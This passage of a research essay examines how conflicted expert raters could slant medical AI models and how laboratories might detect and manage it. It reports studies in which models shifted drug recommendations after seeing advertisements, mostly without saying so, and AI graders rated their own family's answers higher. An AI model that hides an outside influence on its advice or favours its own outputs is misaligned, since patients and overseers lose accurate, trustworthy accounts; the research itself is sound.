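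Lyu and colleagues did not study conflicts of interest, so the following example is an inference from their method. Suppose the consultant for drug A sits on a panel of three, and her two colleagues choose at random between equally good answers. Without her bias, drug A would win half the time. Since she always picks it, drug A loses only when both colleagues choose drug B, so it wins 75% of the time. GPT-5.1 then has to write criteria that explain why the drug A answer was better. It might reasonably write "mentions convenient dosing", and two honest physicians might reasonably approve that. If the criterion became a principle about medication, it could affect thousands of questions about other drugs and diseases, including many the consultant never saw.

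The method also filters criteria, because each principle summarises patterns that recur across many rubrics. Even at seven criteria each, the drafts contained about 49,000 criteria, or more than 400 for every principle, so one odd criterion from one consultant would probably disappear. The filter would be weaker in a narrow field. If three cardiologists had written most of the rubrics on heart drugs, one person's habit could easily look like a pattern.

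An interest that a whole profession shares would pass through the filter much more easily. Doctors who have never met may include advice to see a specialist in hundreds of rubrics. That advice would then look like a consensus, whether it mainly helped patients or doctors.

Condensing the rubrics does make them easier to check. A reviewer from outside the specialty could read 119 principles in an afternoon, but could hardly get through tens of thousands of criteria in that time.

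A slant in example answers might spread less to new questions than a slant in criteria. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce good answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 new questions showed no lasting improvement. But an overall score is a crude measure, because a model could pick up the name of one drug from examples even if it failed to learn general medical judgement from them.

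### A drug advertisement before the question

An experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 closely resembles the two-drug example, although the researchers did not train any models. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Sometimes the models received only the case, and sometimes a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came immediately before it. The patient and the treatment options stayed the same.

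Across 258,559 answers, the models chose a drug 35% of the time without an advertisement for it and 47.6% of the time with one. The physician Jeannot (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that in the main experiment the models had to pick one of four drugs, and that the advertisement described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. Even a weak influence could cause such a reversal if the model rated the drugs almost equally to begin with.

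The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among clinically appropriate treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Mahmud Omar, the study's first author, said the influence "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations" because the answers still looked medically sound.

The explanations gave readers little warning either, since only 29.9% of free-text answers mentioned the advertisement. Jeannot reports that this share ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, while other answers repeated 19.4%. The models' stated confidence did not change.

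Results differed widely between developers. The advertised drug gained more than 20 percentage points with each of the three Gemini models from Google, and between 3 and 18 points with OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models from Anthropic showed no clear effect. The researchers used versions from February 2026, so newer models may behave differently. The differences suggest that models need not be this easy to influence, but they don't show which part of a developer's training was responsible.

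An advertisement in the prompt caused the slant in this experiment, so the result shows what a slant among acceptable drugs looks like to a patient or a reviewer, but doesn't show that raters produce one. The researchers could measure the slant only because they had the same model's answers without the advertisement. Someone who suspects that a model learned to favour drug A in training has no such comparison unless the laboratory trains a second model without the suspect ratings.

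A slant that comes from the prompt may also be easier to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. A short request added by the user removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Nobody has shown that such a request would undo a preference learned in training. A table of prices, side effects and doses might at least let a patient see what the model had left out in favour of drug A.

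### Audits of models in use

Auditors can also look for slants in models as released. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models from eight developers what they would recommend in 19 mental health cases. They presented each case in three versions, from a clinician, a relative and the person affected. They collected 35,055 answers and used another model to pick out every treatment named.

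The researchers deliberately gave the audit no answer key, because experts disagree about which treatments suit its cases. This makes the audit well suited to studying choices among acceptable options, all of which an answer key would mark correct. The researchers also recorded treatments under the names the models used, then matched brand and generic names to a common list. A generic name identifies the active ingredient, while a brand name identifies one company's product, so a model that habitually uses the brand name gives that company free publicity even when the medical advice is the same.

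The wording of the question affected the results. Models mostly recommended treatments that they also rated well when given a full list of options. But when asked specifically about medications, for example, they more often named treatments that they rated below zero as a first choice, usually with conditions attached. Many models also gave clinicians something like a consultation and lay users simpler, more hedged advice. An auditor who tested only doctors' questions could therefore miss a slant that patients encounter, or find one that they don't.

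A larger audit, published in *Nature Health* in October 2026, tested brand preference directly. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* ("AI models' drug recommendations concentrate on particular products"; Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2026) describes about 880,000 recommendations from five models. Each combination of disease and active ingredient had several products available, but the first choice was one particular product in an average of 97.5% of cases. The models tended to prefer original brands to generics, which could raise drug spending considerably.

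*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports that the models' choices were associated with how well known a product was and how visible it was online, and that they often differed from what doctors prescribe. The training text is therefore a likely source of the preference, since well-known brands appear in it more often. This preference also differs in kind from the one in the two-drug example, because products with the same active ingredient usually differ much more in price than in their effect on the patient.

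Advice that consistently leans one way can change what happens to patients even if it doesn't favour any product. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reported a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them.

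Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Among those who did, the estimated effects were about six times as large, with prescriptions down 27 points and tests up 16.

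These changes may have been good for patients. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, and the researchers found no sign of worse short-term health. They could not rule out that some patients missed a useful drug or had an unnecessary test. Total spending did not change.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer could lose money if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. They point out that one aim of OpenAI's published guidelines at the time was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because it randomised access to the chatbot rather than how the developer trained it. Doctors who rate answers might also reward warnings about antibiotics because they think the warnings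 are right, and the chatbot could have picked up its caution from medical websites, which contain many such warnings.

### Why an audit can't identify the source

Suppose an audit finds that a model recommends drug A in 60% of cases where guidelines accept both drugs. Raters who consult for drug A's maker could have caused this. So could the pretraining text, if drug A has had more trials, news coverage and marketing. Or the developer might have told graders to prefer the drug with fewer legal warnings, which happened to be drug A. An auditor who sees only the answers could not tell which of these was the cause.

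Some influences enter when the model answers, after training is over. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots answered questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information promoted by private medical providers. They could have drawn this from the providers' web pages, even if no rater had favoured those providers. Flathers and colleagues avoided one such influence by sending their questions without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company can add to every conversation. Leaving out the system prompt can't remove a policy the developer has already trained into the model.

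*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, cites audits outside medicine in which AI systems favoured products or services connected with their own provider. In consumer health, the review found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choice. Neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering, but two studies are weak evidence that it does not happen.

Checking whether a model favours drugs whose makers pay doctors the most would not identify the raters' influence, because companies tend to promote the same product to doctors, patients and the press. A model that had learned only from public text could therefore favour the same drugs as one that had learned from paid consultants.

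Comparing a model before and after post-training would help more. If it recommended drug A 60% of the time before post-training, the raters did not create the preference, although they failed to correct it. If the figure rose from 50% to 60%, something in post-training caused the rise, but it could be the expert ratings, a company rule or feedback written by another model. To isolate the consultants' effect, the laboratory would have to repeat the training without their ratings and leave everything else the same. Even then, the effects of the separate causes might not sum to the total change, because training multiplies the odds the model starts with.

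Outsiders can make the first of these comparisons for some openly released models, whose developers also publish the version from before post-training. For closed models, they generally have neither the earlier version nor the ratings, and they may not even be able to test the same model twice. Only five of the 41 models in Flathers and colleagues' audit had a dated version that the researchers could hold fixed, and developers can update some of the others without notice. If such a model began to favour drug A next month, an auditor might notice the change but would not know whether new raters, new text or a new policy had caused it. The laboratory could at least start by checking the ratings for a consultant's preference, which would not yet be mixed with the effects of other causes.

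## Finding conflicted ratings in rating data

A laboratory or its data vendor can check who gave each rating, which an auditor of the finished model cannot do. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these records with expert raters' outside interests. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026) is the closest published work, and it investigates why doctors disagreed in their grades on OpenAI's medical test.

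### What the HealthBench grades show

The data consist of 60,896 judgements by 186 anonymous doctors on whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. Usually two doctors judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The analysis divides the variance of these yes-or-no judgements, a measure of how much they differ from one another, into three parts.

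| Part | What it measures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Some doctors pass more answers than others do overall | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | Answers meet some criteria more often than others | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A variance of 0.0043 means that a doctor's pass rate typically differs from the average by about 6.6 percentage points. If the average doctor passes 76% of answers, roughly two thirds of doctors would pass between 69% and 82%.

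The analysis treats the remainder as disagreement about particular cases, but some of it must come from differences in the quality of the answers, because the calculation has no separate term for the answer. These differences account for a little over a quarter of the remainder, according to a rough estimate from the disagreement rate. The rest combines doctors' reactions to particular answers with inconsistency, such as grading more harshly at the end of a long day. The two can't be separated because no doctor graded the same case twice.

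### Why 2.4% is not reassuring

The 2.4% measures only how lenient each doctor is overall. A conflict of interest usually affects a doctor's ratings of a few products, so individual doctors' biases could still matter.

Suppose 10% of raters have a tie to some company, and the tie shifts their judgement by 20 percentage points on the 5% of items that involve the company's product. Each of these raters' averages over all items then shifts by only 1 point. The added variance between raters is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.000009, or about 0.2% of the doctor component. Even a 50-point shift, enough to turn a 50% chance of choosing drug A into a certainty, would add only about 1.3%.

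The slant is an interaction between rater and product. The cardiologist is not generous in general, and her colleagues don't especially like drug A, so only her ratings of drug A are unusual. In the same example, the interaction adds a variance of about 0.00017, which is nearly 20 times what the ties add to the differences between raters' averages but only about 0.1% of the remainder. Someone studying the overall shares of variance would miss it unless they looked specifically for that combination of rater and product.

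The analysis tested one interaction, between the doctor and the criterion. Adding it halved the criterion's share and left the remainder unchanged. This suggests doctors differ more in how they apply particular criteria than in how lenient they are overall. But there were only 34 criteria, and they covered general matters such as whether the answer asked for missing context or referred emergencies. A doctor's preference for one company's drug would not normally show up in a judgement about emergency referrals.

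Screening out unusual raters would not help much either. The analysis identified seven doctors whose grading was out of line with their colleagues', and removing their votes reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A cardiologist who favours drug A in close cases, and otherwise grades like everyone else, would probably not have been among the seven.

Outsiders cannot extend this analysis much because the graders are anonymous. The published records also omit the doctors' specialties, which had to be guessed from the questions each doctor received. Exactly two doctors graded 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements are ties, with no majority to show which doctor's rating was unusual.

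### Comparing raters who have a tie with raters who don't

Researchers have already run a suitable test for conflicted ratings on gymnastics judges, whose national ties to gymnasts are public. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle*, examined marks from 21 competitions. They compared each mark with the panel's median mark for the same routine, adjusted for how harsh or generous the judge usually was, and checked whether judges still marked their compatriots higher.

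Judges in men's artistic gymnastics favored gymnasts from their own country. The average bonus was 0.43 of the normal spread in judges' errors, and it rose to 0.68 for the best finalists. Only 1.9% of the marks in that discipline went to compatriots, so the bias would have had almost no effect on the judges' overall averages. Judges in acrobatics and trampoline showed no such bias.

A laboratory could do the same for the two-drug example. It would first find the comparisons in which one answer recommends drug A and the other drug B. For each rater, it would record any tie to either maker at the time of the rating, using the rater's own declaration and, for doctors in the United States, the Open Payments register. It would then compare how often raters with and without a tie to drug A's maker chose drug A.

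Comparisons that don't involve the company serve as a control. Suppose consultants for drug A's maker choose drug A 60% of the time and other cardiologists choose it 50% of the time. Drug A is the newer drug, and the consultants may simply prefer new drugs. The laboratory could check this by looking at how both groups rate other pairs of new and old drugs whose makers pay neither group. If the consultants choose the newer drug in 54% of those comparisons and the others in 50%, a preference for new drugs could explain four of the ten percentage points. The other six would need another explanation, and the consultants' tie to drug A's maker would be the obvious one.

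Psychologists and educational researchers have a standard way to fit all of this at once. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of the thing rated, the difficulty of each question about it and the severity of each rater. Analysts can add a term for "differential rater functioning", meaning that a rater is severe or generous only towards certain items. For a yes-or-no criterion, a version for conflicts of interest might be

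ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity + γ × *T*

*p* is the probability that the rater passes the answer. *T* is 1 if she has a tie to the maker of the drug the answer recommends, and 0 otherwise. γ is zero if ties make no difference. If a tie raised the chance of a pass from 50% to 60%, γ would be about 0.4.

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the method to nine language models that rated hateful comments. They found that the models' ratings differed systematically from those of human raters, including in how much they depended on the group a comment targeted. The models could also agree well with one another on a question even when its response scale didn't work properly. A laboratory that monitors only agreement between raters could miss a problem in a similar way.

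Comparing raters who have ties with those who don't works best if they all judge the same items, or a random selection of them. Otherwise, any difference in their ratings may come from the questions they received. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable design. All ten physicians rated the same 200 questions, and the researchers randomly assigned another 3,600 among nine of them, with two physicians per question. They kept each physician's ratings as well as the consensus.

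The researchers did not study the physicians' outside interests, but they ran the equivalent test on AI graders. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families rated the same answers. The tie between grader and answer was easy to establish because the researchers knew which model had written each answer.

Publishing each rater's labels separately also allows a simpler check, which is to leave out the conflicted raters and see whether the result holds. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had three raters, one of whom was its author, who declared this as a conflict of interest. The other two were clinicians with no ties to the companies whose models they judged. The study's conclusion that human raters were lenient held on the two clinicians' labels alone. A laboratory could likewise remove the ratings of everyone with a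 tie to drug A's maker and see whether the preference for drug A disappears.

### How many ratings the test needs

A laboratory might want an 80% chance of detecting a real slant and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when no slant exists. It would then need about 390 independent ratings from each group to tell 60% from 50%, or about 93 from each group to tell 70% from 50%.

These figures assume that every rating comes from a different person. Twenty ratings from one cardiologist contain less information than one rating from each of twenty cardiologists, because her opinion of the two drugs affects every rating she gives. The required number of ratings grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings. With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9.

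The table applies this to four sizes of slant. The two smallest are the differences Mitchell and colleagues found when they compared oncologists with themselves.

| Share choosing drug A, with and without a tie | Independent ratings per group | Ratings per group at 20 per rater | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 93 | 270 | 14 |
| 60% and 50% | 390 | 1,130 | 57 |
| 57.4% and 50% | 710 | 2,060 | 103 |
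| 51.7% and 50% | 13,600 | 39,400 | 1,970 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and cardiologists could easily be more consistent than that about two familiar drugs. Collecting more ratings from the same people would help only to a limited extent. With a correlation of 0.1, a laboratory would need at least 39 raters in each group to reliably detect a 10-point slant, however many comparisons each rater made.

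OpenAI's network has an average of ten doctors per specialty, so it probably has too few cardiologists for a test to detect even a 20-point slant towards one drug. A laboratory could get around this by pooling products and testing whether raters favour the products of whichever companies pay them. A dermatologist paid by one company and a cardiologist paid by another would then both count in the same test. But averaging across companies could hide a strong slant towards one company's drug.

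A small test that finds no sign of bias is also weak evidence that there is none. With 100 independent ratings per group and no observed difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 percentage points against drug A to 14 in its favour.

### Changing or hiding the names

Experiments can provide clearer evidence than existing ratings, because the laboratory controls what raters see. For example, it can take a pair of answers that recommend different drugs and swap the drugs' names. Suppose one answer is clear and the other vague. The clear answer recommends drug A in the first version and drug B in the second, and the vague answer recommends the other drug each time. The laboratory randomly assigns each rater one version.

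If names make no difference and 80% of raters prefer the clear answer, raters choose drug A 80% of the time in the first version and 20% in the second, an average of 50%. If consultants for drug A's maker choose it 85% and 30% of the time, their average is 57.5%. The wording is otherwise identical, so the extra 7.5 points must come from the name.

Swapping the drug names only works if the text would be true of either drug. An answer that praises drug A for its once-a-day dose becomes false when the name changes to drug B. Swapping is easiest with two brands of the same ingredient, or two index funds with the same holdings and fees. For drugs that differ, a laboratory could instead mask the names, calling them "drug X" and "drug Y" and listing their doses, prices and side effects. It would then compare the choices raters make with and without the names.

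An experienced cardiologist might recognise a masked drug from its dosing schedule. Masking could also miss the most important kind of influence. If the company's talks have convinced her that convenience matters more than price, she will prefer drug A's profile without knowing its name. The name may also remind her of a safety problem that the list left out, so a gap between masked and named ratings is not always a sign of bias.

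Some researchers have tested for bias in peer review by showing authors' names to one group of reviewers and hiding them from another. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows that such a test can produce too many false alarms if reviewers see the names when they bid for papers. A common procedure for assigning papers to reviewers can cause the same problem. A vendor running a similar test on raters who pick their own tasks would need to hide the drugs' names until the raters had chosen.

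### Planted items and rubrics

A laboratory can also plant items whose correct answer it knows. For example, one answer might recommend drug A but omit a dangerous interaction, while the other is sound. If raters with a tie to drug A's maker miss the omission more often than they miss similar errors about other companies' drugs, the difference is hard to explain as legitimate medical opinion.

However, obvious errors are a poor test of a subtle preference. The stock analysts whom Lin and McNichols studied were biased mainly in judgements that were hard to check, and a cardiologist may behave the same way. She could catch every planted error and still favour drug A whenever both answers were acceptable. The laboratory could learn more by planting a series of comparisons in which the case for drug B gradually gets stronger. Drug B might be slightly cheaper for the patient in the first comparison,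 and drug A might be plainly unsafe in the last. The laboratory could then see how large drug B's advantage has to be before raters with a tie choose it, and whether other raters switch sooner.

These items should describe the patient fully. In the HealthBench grades, doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Telling raters about the patient's kidney function and other medicines could therefore remove some ordinary disagreement that would otherwise hide a slant.

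All of these methods examine choices and grades, but an expert who writes a rubric can influence a model without grading anything. The laboratory could check for this by having its automated grader score two equally good answers, one recommending each drug, against every rubric for that question. If rubrics by experts with a tie gave the answer recommending drug A three more points on average, and other experts' rubrics gave the two answers the same score, the rubrics by experts with a tie would be slanted even if every criterion in them was accurate.

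Comparing experts' rubrics costs little once they are written, since software does the grading. But it requires several experts to write rubrics for the same question, and laboratories usually pay for only one. They could commission a second rubric for a small share of questions. Reviewers could then see what each expert rewarded and what each left out. For example, they might find that the consultants' rubrics never mentioned price but other experts' rubrics did.

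### Finding the ties with software

The simplest way to learn about a rater's ties is to ask her. A laboratory could check her answer against the disclosure statements in her published papers, which software can now read in bulk.

DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) used InfluenceMapper to find industry ties in 2,046 studies of benzene, cobalt and aspartame (*A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*). The tool is based on a version of GPT-4o-mini that its developers trained on 7,861 annotated publications. Two of the researchers checked every tie the tool found.

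| Type of tie | Share of reported ties that were correct: benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Author worked as a consultant | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Author held a job, board seat or shares | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Author received a research grant | 83% | 59% | 54% |

The tool was good at finding consulting ties, which matter most in the two-drug example. However, the benzene and cobalt studies contained only a dozen such ties in total. The tool was much worse at linking research grants to individual authors. DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many ties the tool missed. People had to decide which organisations counted as industry, because names such as "Benzene Health Research Consortium" can sound academic.

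Earlier software was less reliable. In *Relationships among commercial practices and author conflicts of interest in biomedical publishing* (2020), Graham, Majdik and colleagues compared their program with human readers on 1,000 disclosure statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.77 for grants, 0.72 for fees and similar payments, and 0.62 for jobs and shares, which are the strongest ties.

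Part of the difficulty is telling people from companies. In *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition*, Majdik, Graham and colleagues (2024) describe models that mistook the company Eli Lilly for a person and Japanese authors for organisations. After extra training, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.96, while another reached only 0.72. F1 combines the share of a program's findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Around 440 to 530 example sentences were enough for most of the benefit, so a vendor could probably train such a tool within days. After finding the names, the program must still work out who received what from whom.

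Published papers often lack conflict-of-interest statements. In *Conflicts of Interest Publication Disclosures*, Graham, Shiva and colleagues looked for them in 38,705 papers about commonly used drugs. Only 8% of the papers had a statement on PubMed, the main public index of medical research, and the researchers could find no statement anywhere for 10,134. Many expert raters treat patients or advise clients full time and publish nothing, so their own declarations may be the only source of information about their conflicts.

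### What can go wrong

The hardest problem is that an expert with a tie can still be right. A cardiologist who helped run drug A's trials may have good reasons to prefer it, and the linked comparison doesn't show whether her preference comes from expertise or bias. It would help to compare her ratings with those of equally experienced cardiologists who have no tie, and to compare her own ratings before and after she signed the contract. If neither comparison settles the question, someone has to read her reasons and check them against the evidence.

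The comparison also needs raters without the interest, and if a whole profession shares the interest, those raters must come from outside it. A laboratory could compare cardiologists with general practitioners or pharmacists, but these groups differ in knowledge as well as in what they stand to gain.

Testing every rater separately would produce many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 combinations of rater and company, of which 20 are actually slanted. With the power and error rate used above, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 49, so three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a large difference. In the HealthBench analysis, an overall test found that disagreement differed between the 26 specialties, but none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly after the correction. A laboratory would do better to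 choose one main comparison in advance and to retest anyone it flags on new items.

Heiniger and Mercier also warn that a judge who looks biased may simply disagree with the rest of the panel, especially after marking only one or two compatriots. They recommend reviewing those performances before drawing conclusions. The same caution applies to a cardiologist who differs from two colleagues on a few drug comparisons, particularly if both colleagues consult for the maker of drug B.

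Incomplete registers cause a different kind of error. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (2026) matched speakers at a surgical conference to Open Payments, but had to leave out foreign doctors, trainees and researchers who were not physicians. Japanese drug companies each publish their payments on their own websites. According to *Pharmaceutical industry payments to authors of neurology clinical practice guidelines in Japan*, an independent group gathers these records into one database, but the version available to that study covered only 2016 to 2020.

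Ties that the laboratory doesn't know about make a slant look smaller than it is. Suppose raters with a tie choose drug A 60% of the time and raters without one choose it 50% of the time, but a third of the group recorded as having no tie actually has one. That group would then choose drug A about 53% of the time. The apparent slant would shrink from ten points to under seven, and the laboratory would need about 870 independent ratings per group to detect it, instead of 390.

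The gaps are wider in law and finance. Court records show who represented whom in a lawsuit, but most legal advice never reaches a court. A vendor that checks work histories will know which bank or fund manager employs a rater, but probably not which products earn the rater a bonus. A laboratory could compare ratings from broad groups, such as lawyers who mainly represent employers and lawyers who mainly represent workers, but it could rarely test whether a tie to a particular client affects ratings.

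Linking ratings to outside income also intrudes on raters' privacy. The person doing it would hold a doctor's finances, her professional opinions and a statistical estimate of her bias in one file, and a vendor might stop giving her work because of a false alarm. A separate team could match the records under code names and report only group results, but this gives less protection in small groups. If a laboratory has three cardiologists from one country and one of them consults for drug A's maker, her colleagues would know that the group result described her ratings.

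## Remedies that have been tried and what laboratories could adopt

A laboratory that knows about a rater's conflict of interest still has to decide how to handle it. Medicine and finance have tried several remedies, including public disclosure and separating the people who judge from the people who profit. Their results varied, and enforcement often seems to have mattered as much as the rule itself.

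### Disclosure laws

Massachusetts passed one of the stricter state laws requiring drug companies to report their payments to doctors, with reporting from 2009. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes a study by Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin that compared over 2,700 doctors at the state's academic medical centres with nearly 2,600 in four other states. In the two years after the law took effect, the Massachusetts doctors wrote an estimated 135,000 fewer prescriptions for marketed drugs, a fall of about 4%. But there was no significant change among the doctors who received the most from companies, and a laboratory would worry most about experts like them.

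Disclosure may not explain all of the 4%. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) reports that the same law also banned gifts and required companies to train their staff and audit their own compliance.

A more recent test found almost no effect. In 2021 the federal register began to cover physician assistants, nurse practitioners and clinical nurse specialists. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) used 10.1 billion Medicare prescription claims to compare these clinicians with doctors, who were already covered. They estimate that the change raised the newly covered clinicians' share of generic prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, which they call clinically insignificant. Even the direction of the effect depends on the statistical model. In the raw averages, the generic share rose less among the newly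 covered clinicians (2.27 points) than among doctors (2.58 points). The small positive effect appears only after adjustments, including one for the two groups' different trends.

Disclosure might also reduce conflicts of interest by leading companies to pay fewer doctors. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied four large drug companies. After the act, these companies bought meals for nearly 900 fewer doctors per state each year in both main comparisons, but travel payments did not change significantly. The industry spends an estimated $180 million a year to comply with the act.

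Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed payments from 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Average payments did not change significantly when the data went online, and they may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. One possible reason is that companies can use the data too. McCartney (2025), in *Conflicts of interest in healthcare*, cites evidence that the industry uses such data to look for influential doctors. A laboratory that published its raters' names and ties would therefore give drug companies a list of its raters. It could publish totals for each specialty instead.

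Cheng and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that disclosure works if the law carries strong penalties, but their evidence is weaker than their claim suggests. After the federal law took effect, travel payments fell 44% in Maryland relative to Massachusetts, which could already fine companies up to $5,000 per violation. They infer that Massachusetts's own law had earlier produced the same cut. They find no significant effect in three states with weaker laws, but each comparison covers only two states over four years. In one of these, payments in Idaho fell about 51% relative to Minnesota, which had a weak law, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

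For expert rating, disclosure to the laboratory is more useful than disclosure to the public. Sah (2023) argues in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians' Relationships With Industry?* that disclosure only identifies a conflict, so that an institution can decide how to manage it. On that view, a disclosure form that nobody acts on is nearly worthless, and the coin-jar experiment suggests it could even make raters less restrained. Forms also miss professional interests, because raters such as cardiologists don't think to declare their specialty as a conflict.

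### How accurate declarations are

Most vendors would have to rely on what raters tell them, and experts often leave payments out. The closest comparison is the doctors who write and edit UpToDate and DynaMed, two online reference works that other doctors consult while treating patients. Both require contributors to declare relevant financial ties every year. *Examination of Potential Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures by Contributors* (VanDeMark, Woloszyn and colleagues, 2022) checked the disclosures of 179 American contributors against Open Payments. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) did the same for eye-care guideline authors.

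| Experts | Declared nothing | Of these, had a recorded payment |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate contributors: VanDeMark and colleagues | 76 | 44 (58%) |
| DynaMed contributors: VanDeMark and colleagues | 42 | 35 (83%) |
| Eye-care guideline authors: Nguyen and colleagues | 149 | 81 (54%) |

These figures overstate the concealment. In the UpToDate and DynaMed study, a $15 lunch from a company with no connection to the article counted as a mismatch. The median undeclared total over six years was $3,608 at UpToDate and $1,403 at DynaMed. VanDeMark and colleagues looked more closely at seven of the best-paid contributors who had declared nothing. Only one had an article that mentioned a paying company's product by brand name, and that company had paid the contributor $4,695.

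*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, a study of a surgical conference, found that about half of authors with a significant potential conflict (82 of 165) declared nothing. It counted only ties large enough to meet its definition of significant. The study's overall figure, that 88% of authors disclosed appropriately, looks more reassuring because it covers all 683 authors, most of whom had no significant tie to disclose.

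A vendor could get better answers by replacing a yearly form about "relevant interests" with a narrower question on the task screen. For example, it could ask a cardiologist whose task involves two drugs whether the maker of either has paid her in the past three years. This would also help raters who have forgotten the policy. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites interviews at two Californian universities in which fewer than half of the clinical researchers could describe their institution's rules. VanDeMark and colleagues suggest that editors without ties check contributors at random against the payment records. A vendor could check an American doctor this way in minutes, but it would have much less to check against for lawyers, bankers and most foreign doctors.

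### Restrictions on drug company visits

A stronger remedy is to limit the interest itself. Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres restricted visits by drug company sales representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) matched 2,126 doctors at 19 of these centres in five states with 24,593 similar doctors who were not subject to such a policy.

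For each doctor, the researchers tracked each drug's monthly share of prescriptions within its class. They compared the change at the centres with the change among the matched doctors, so that a general shift towards generics would cancel out. The data covered 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class, and it then lost 1.67 percentage points (95% interval 1.18 to 2.18). Drugs that representatives did not promote started at 14.2% and gained 0.84 points. Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017) reports that more than 95% of these unpromoted drugs were generics. The fall in promoted drugs was modest, but it amounted to about 9% of their previous share.

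Most of the effect seems to have come from strict policies. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that limited gifts, limited representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight centres. If the type of policy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The stricter centres may also have had doctors who were more willing to change, so the comparison does not prove that enforcement was responsible. A 2026 review of painkiller prescribing, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, also found significant reductions mainly where restrictions were comprehensive.

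A laboratory could require by contract that a cardiologist accept nothing from the makers of products in her assigned questions while she is rating and for some months before and after, though it cannot keep their sales representatives out of her clinic. Most cardiologists should agree readily, because a few hours of rating a week would pay far more than they receive from industry. A doctor who earns six figures from consulting would refuse, and the laboratory would lose her knowledge.

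Restrictions can also leave doctors with less information. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that places with limits on drug marketing adopted new medicines more slowly and used them less. Whether that harms or protects patients depends on whether the new drug is better. The laboratory could give raters a neutral summary of recent trials in place of what the representative would have told them. A contract condition would still not cover beliefs that raters formed during earlier consulting work or any of their professional interests.

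### Rules about who may sit on a panel

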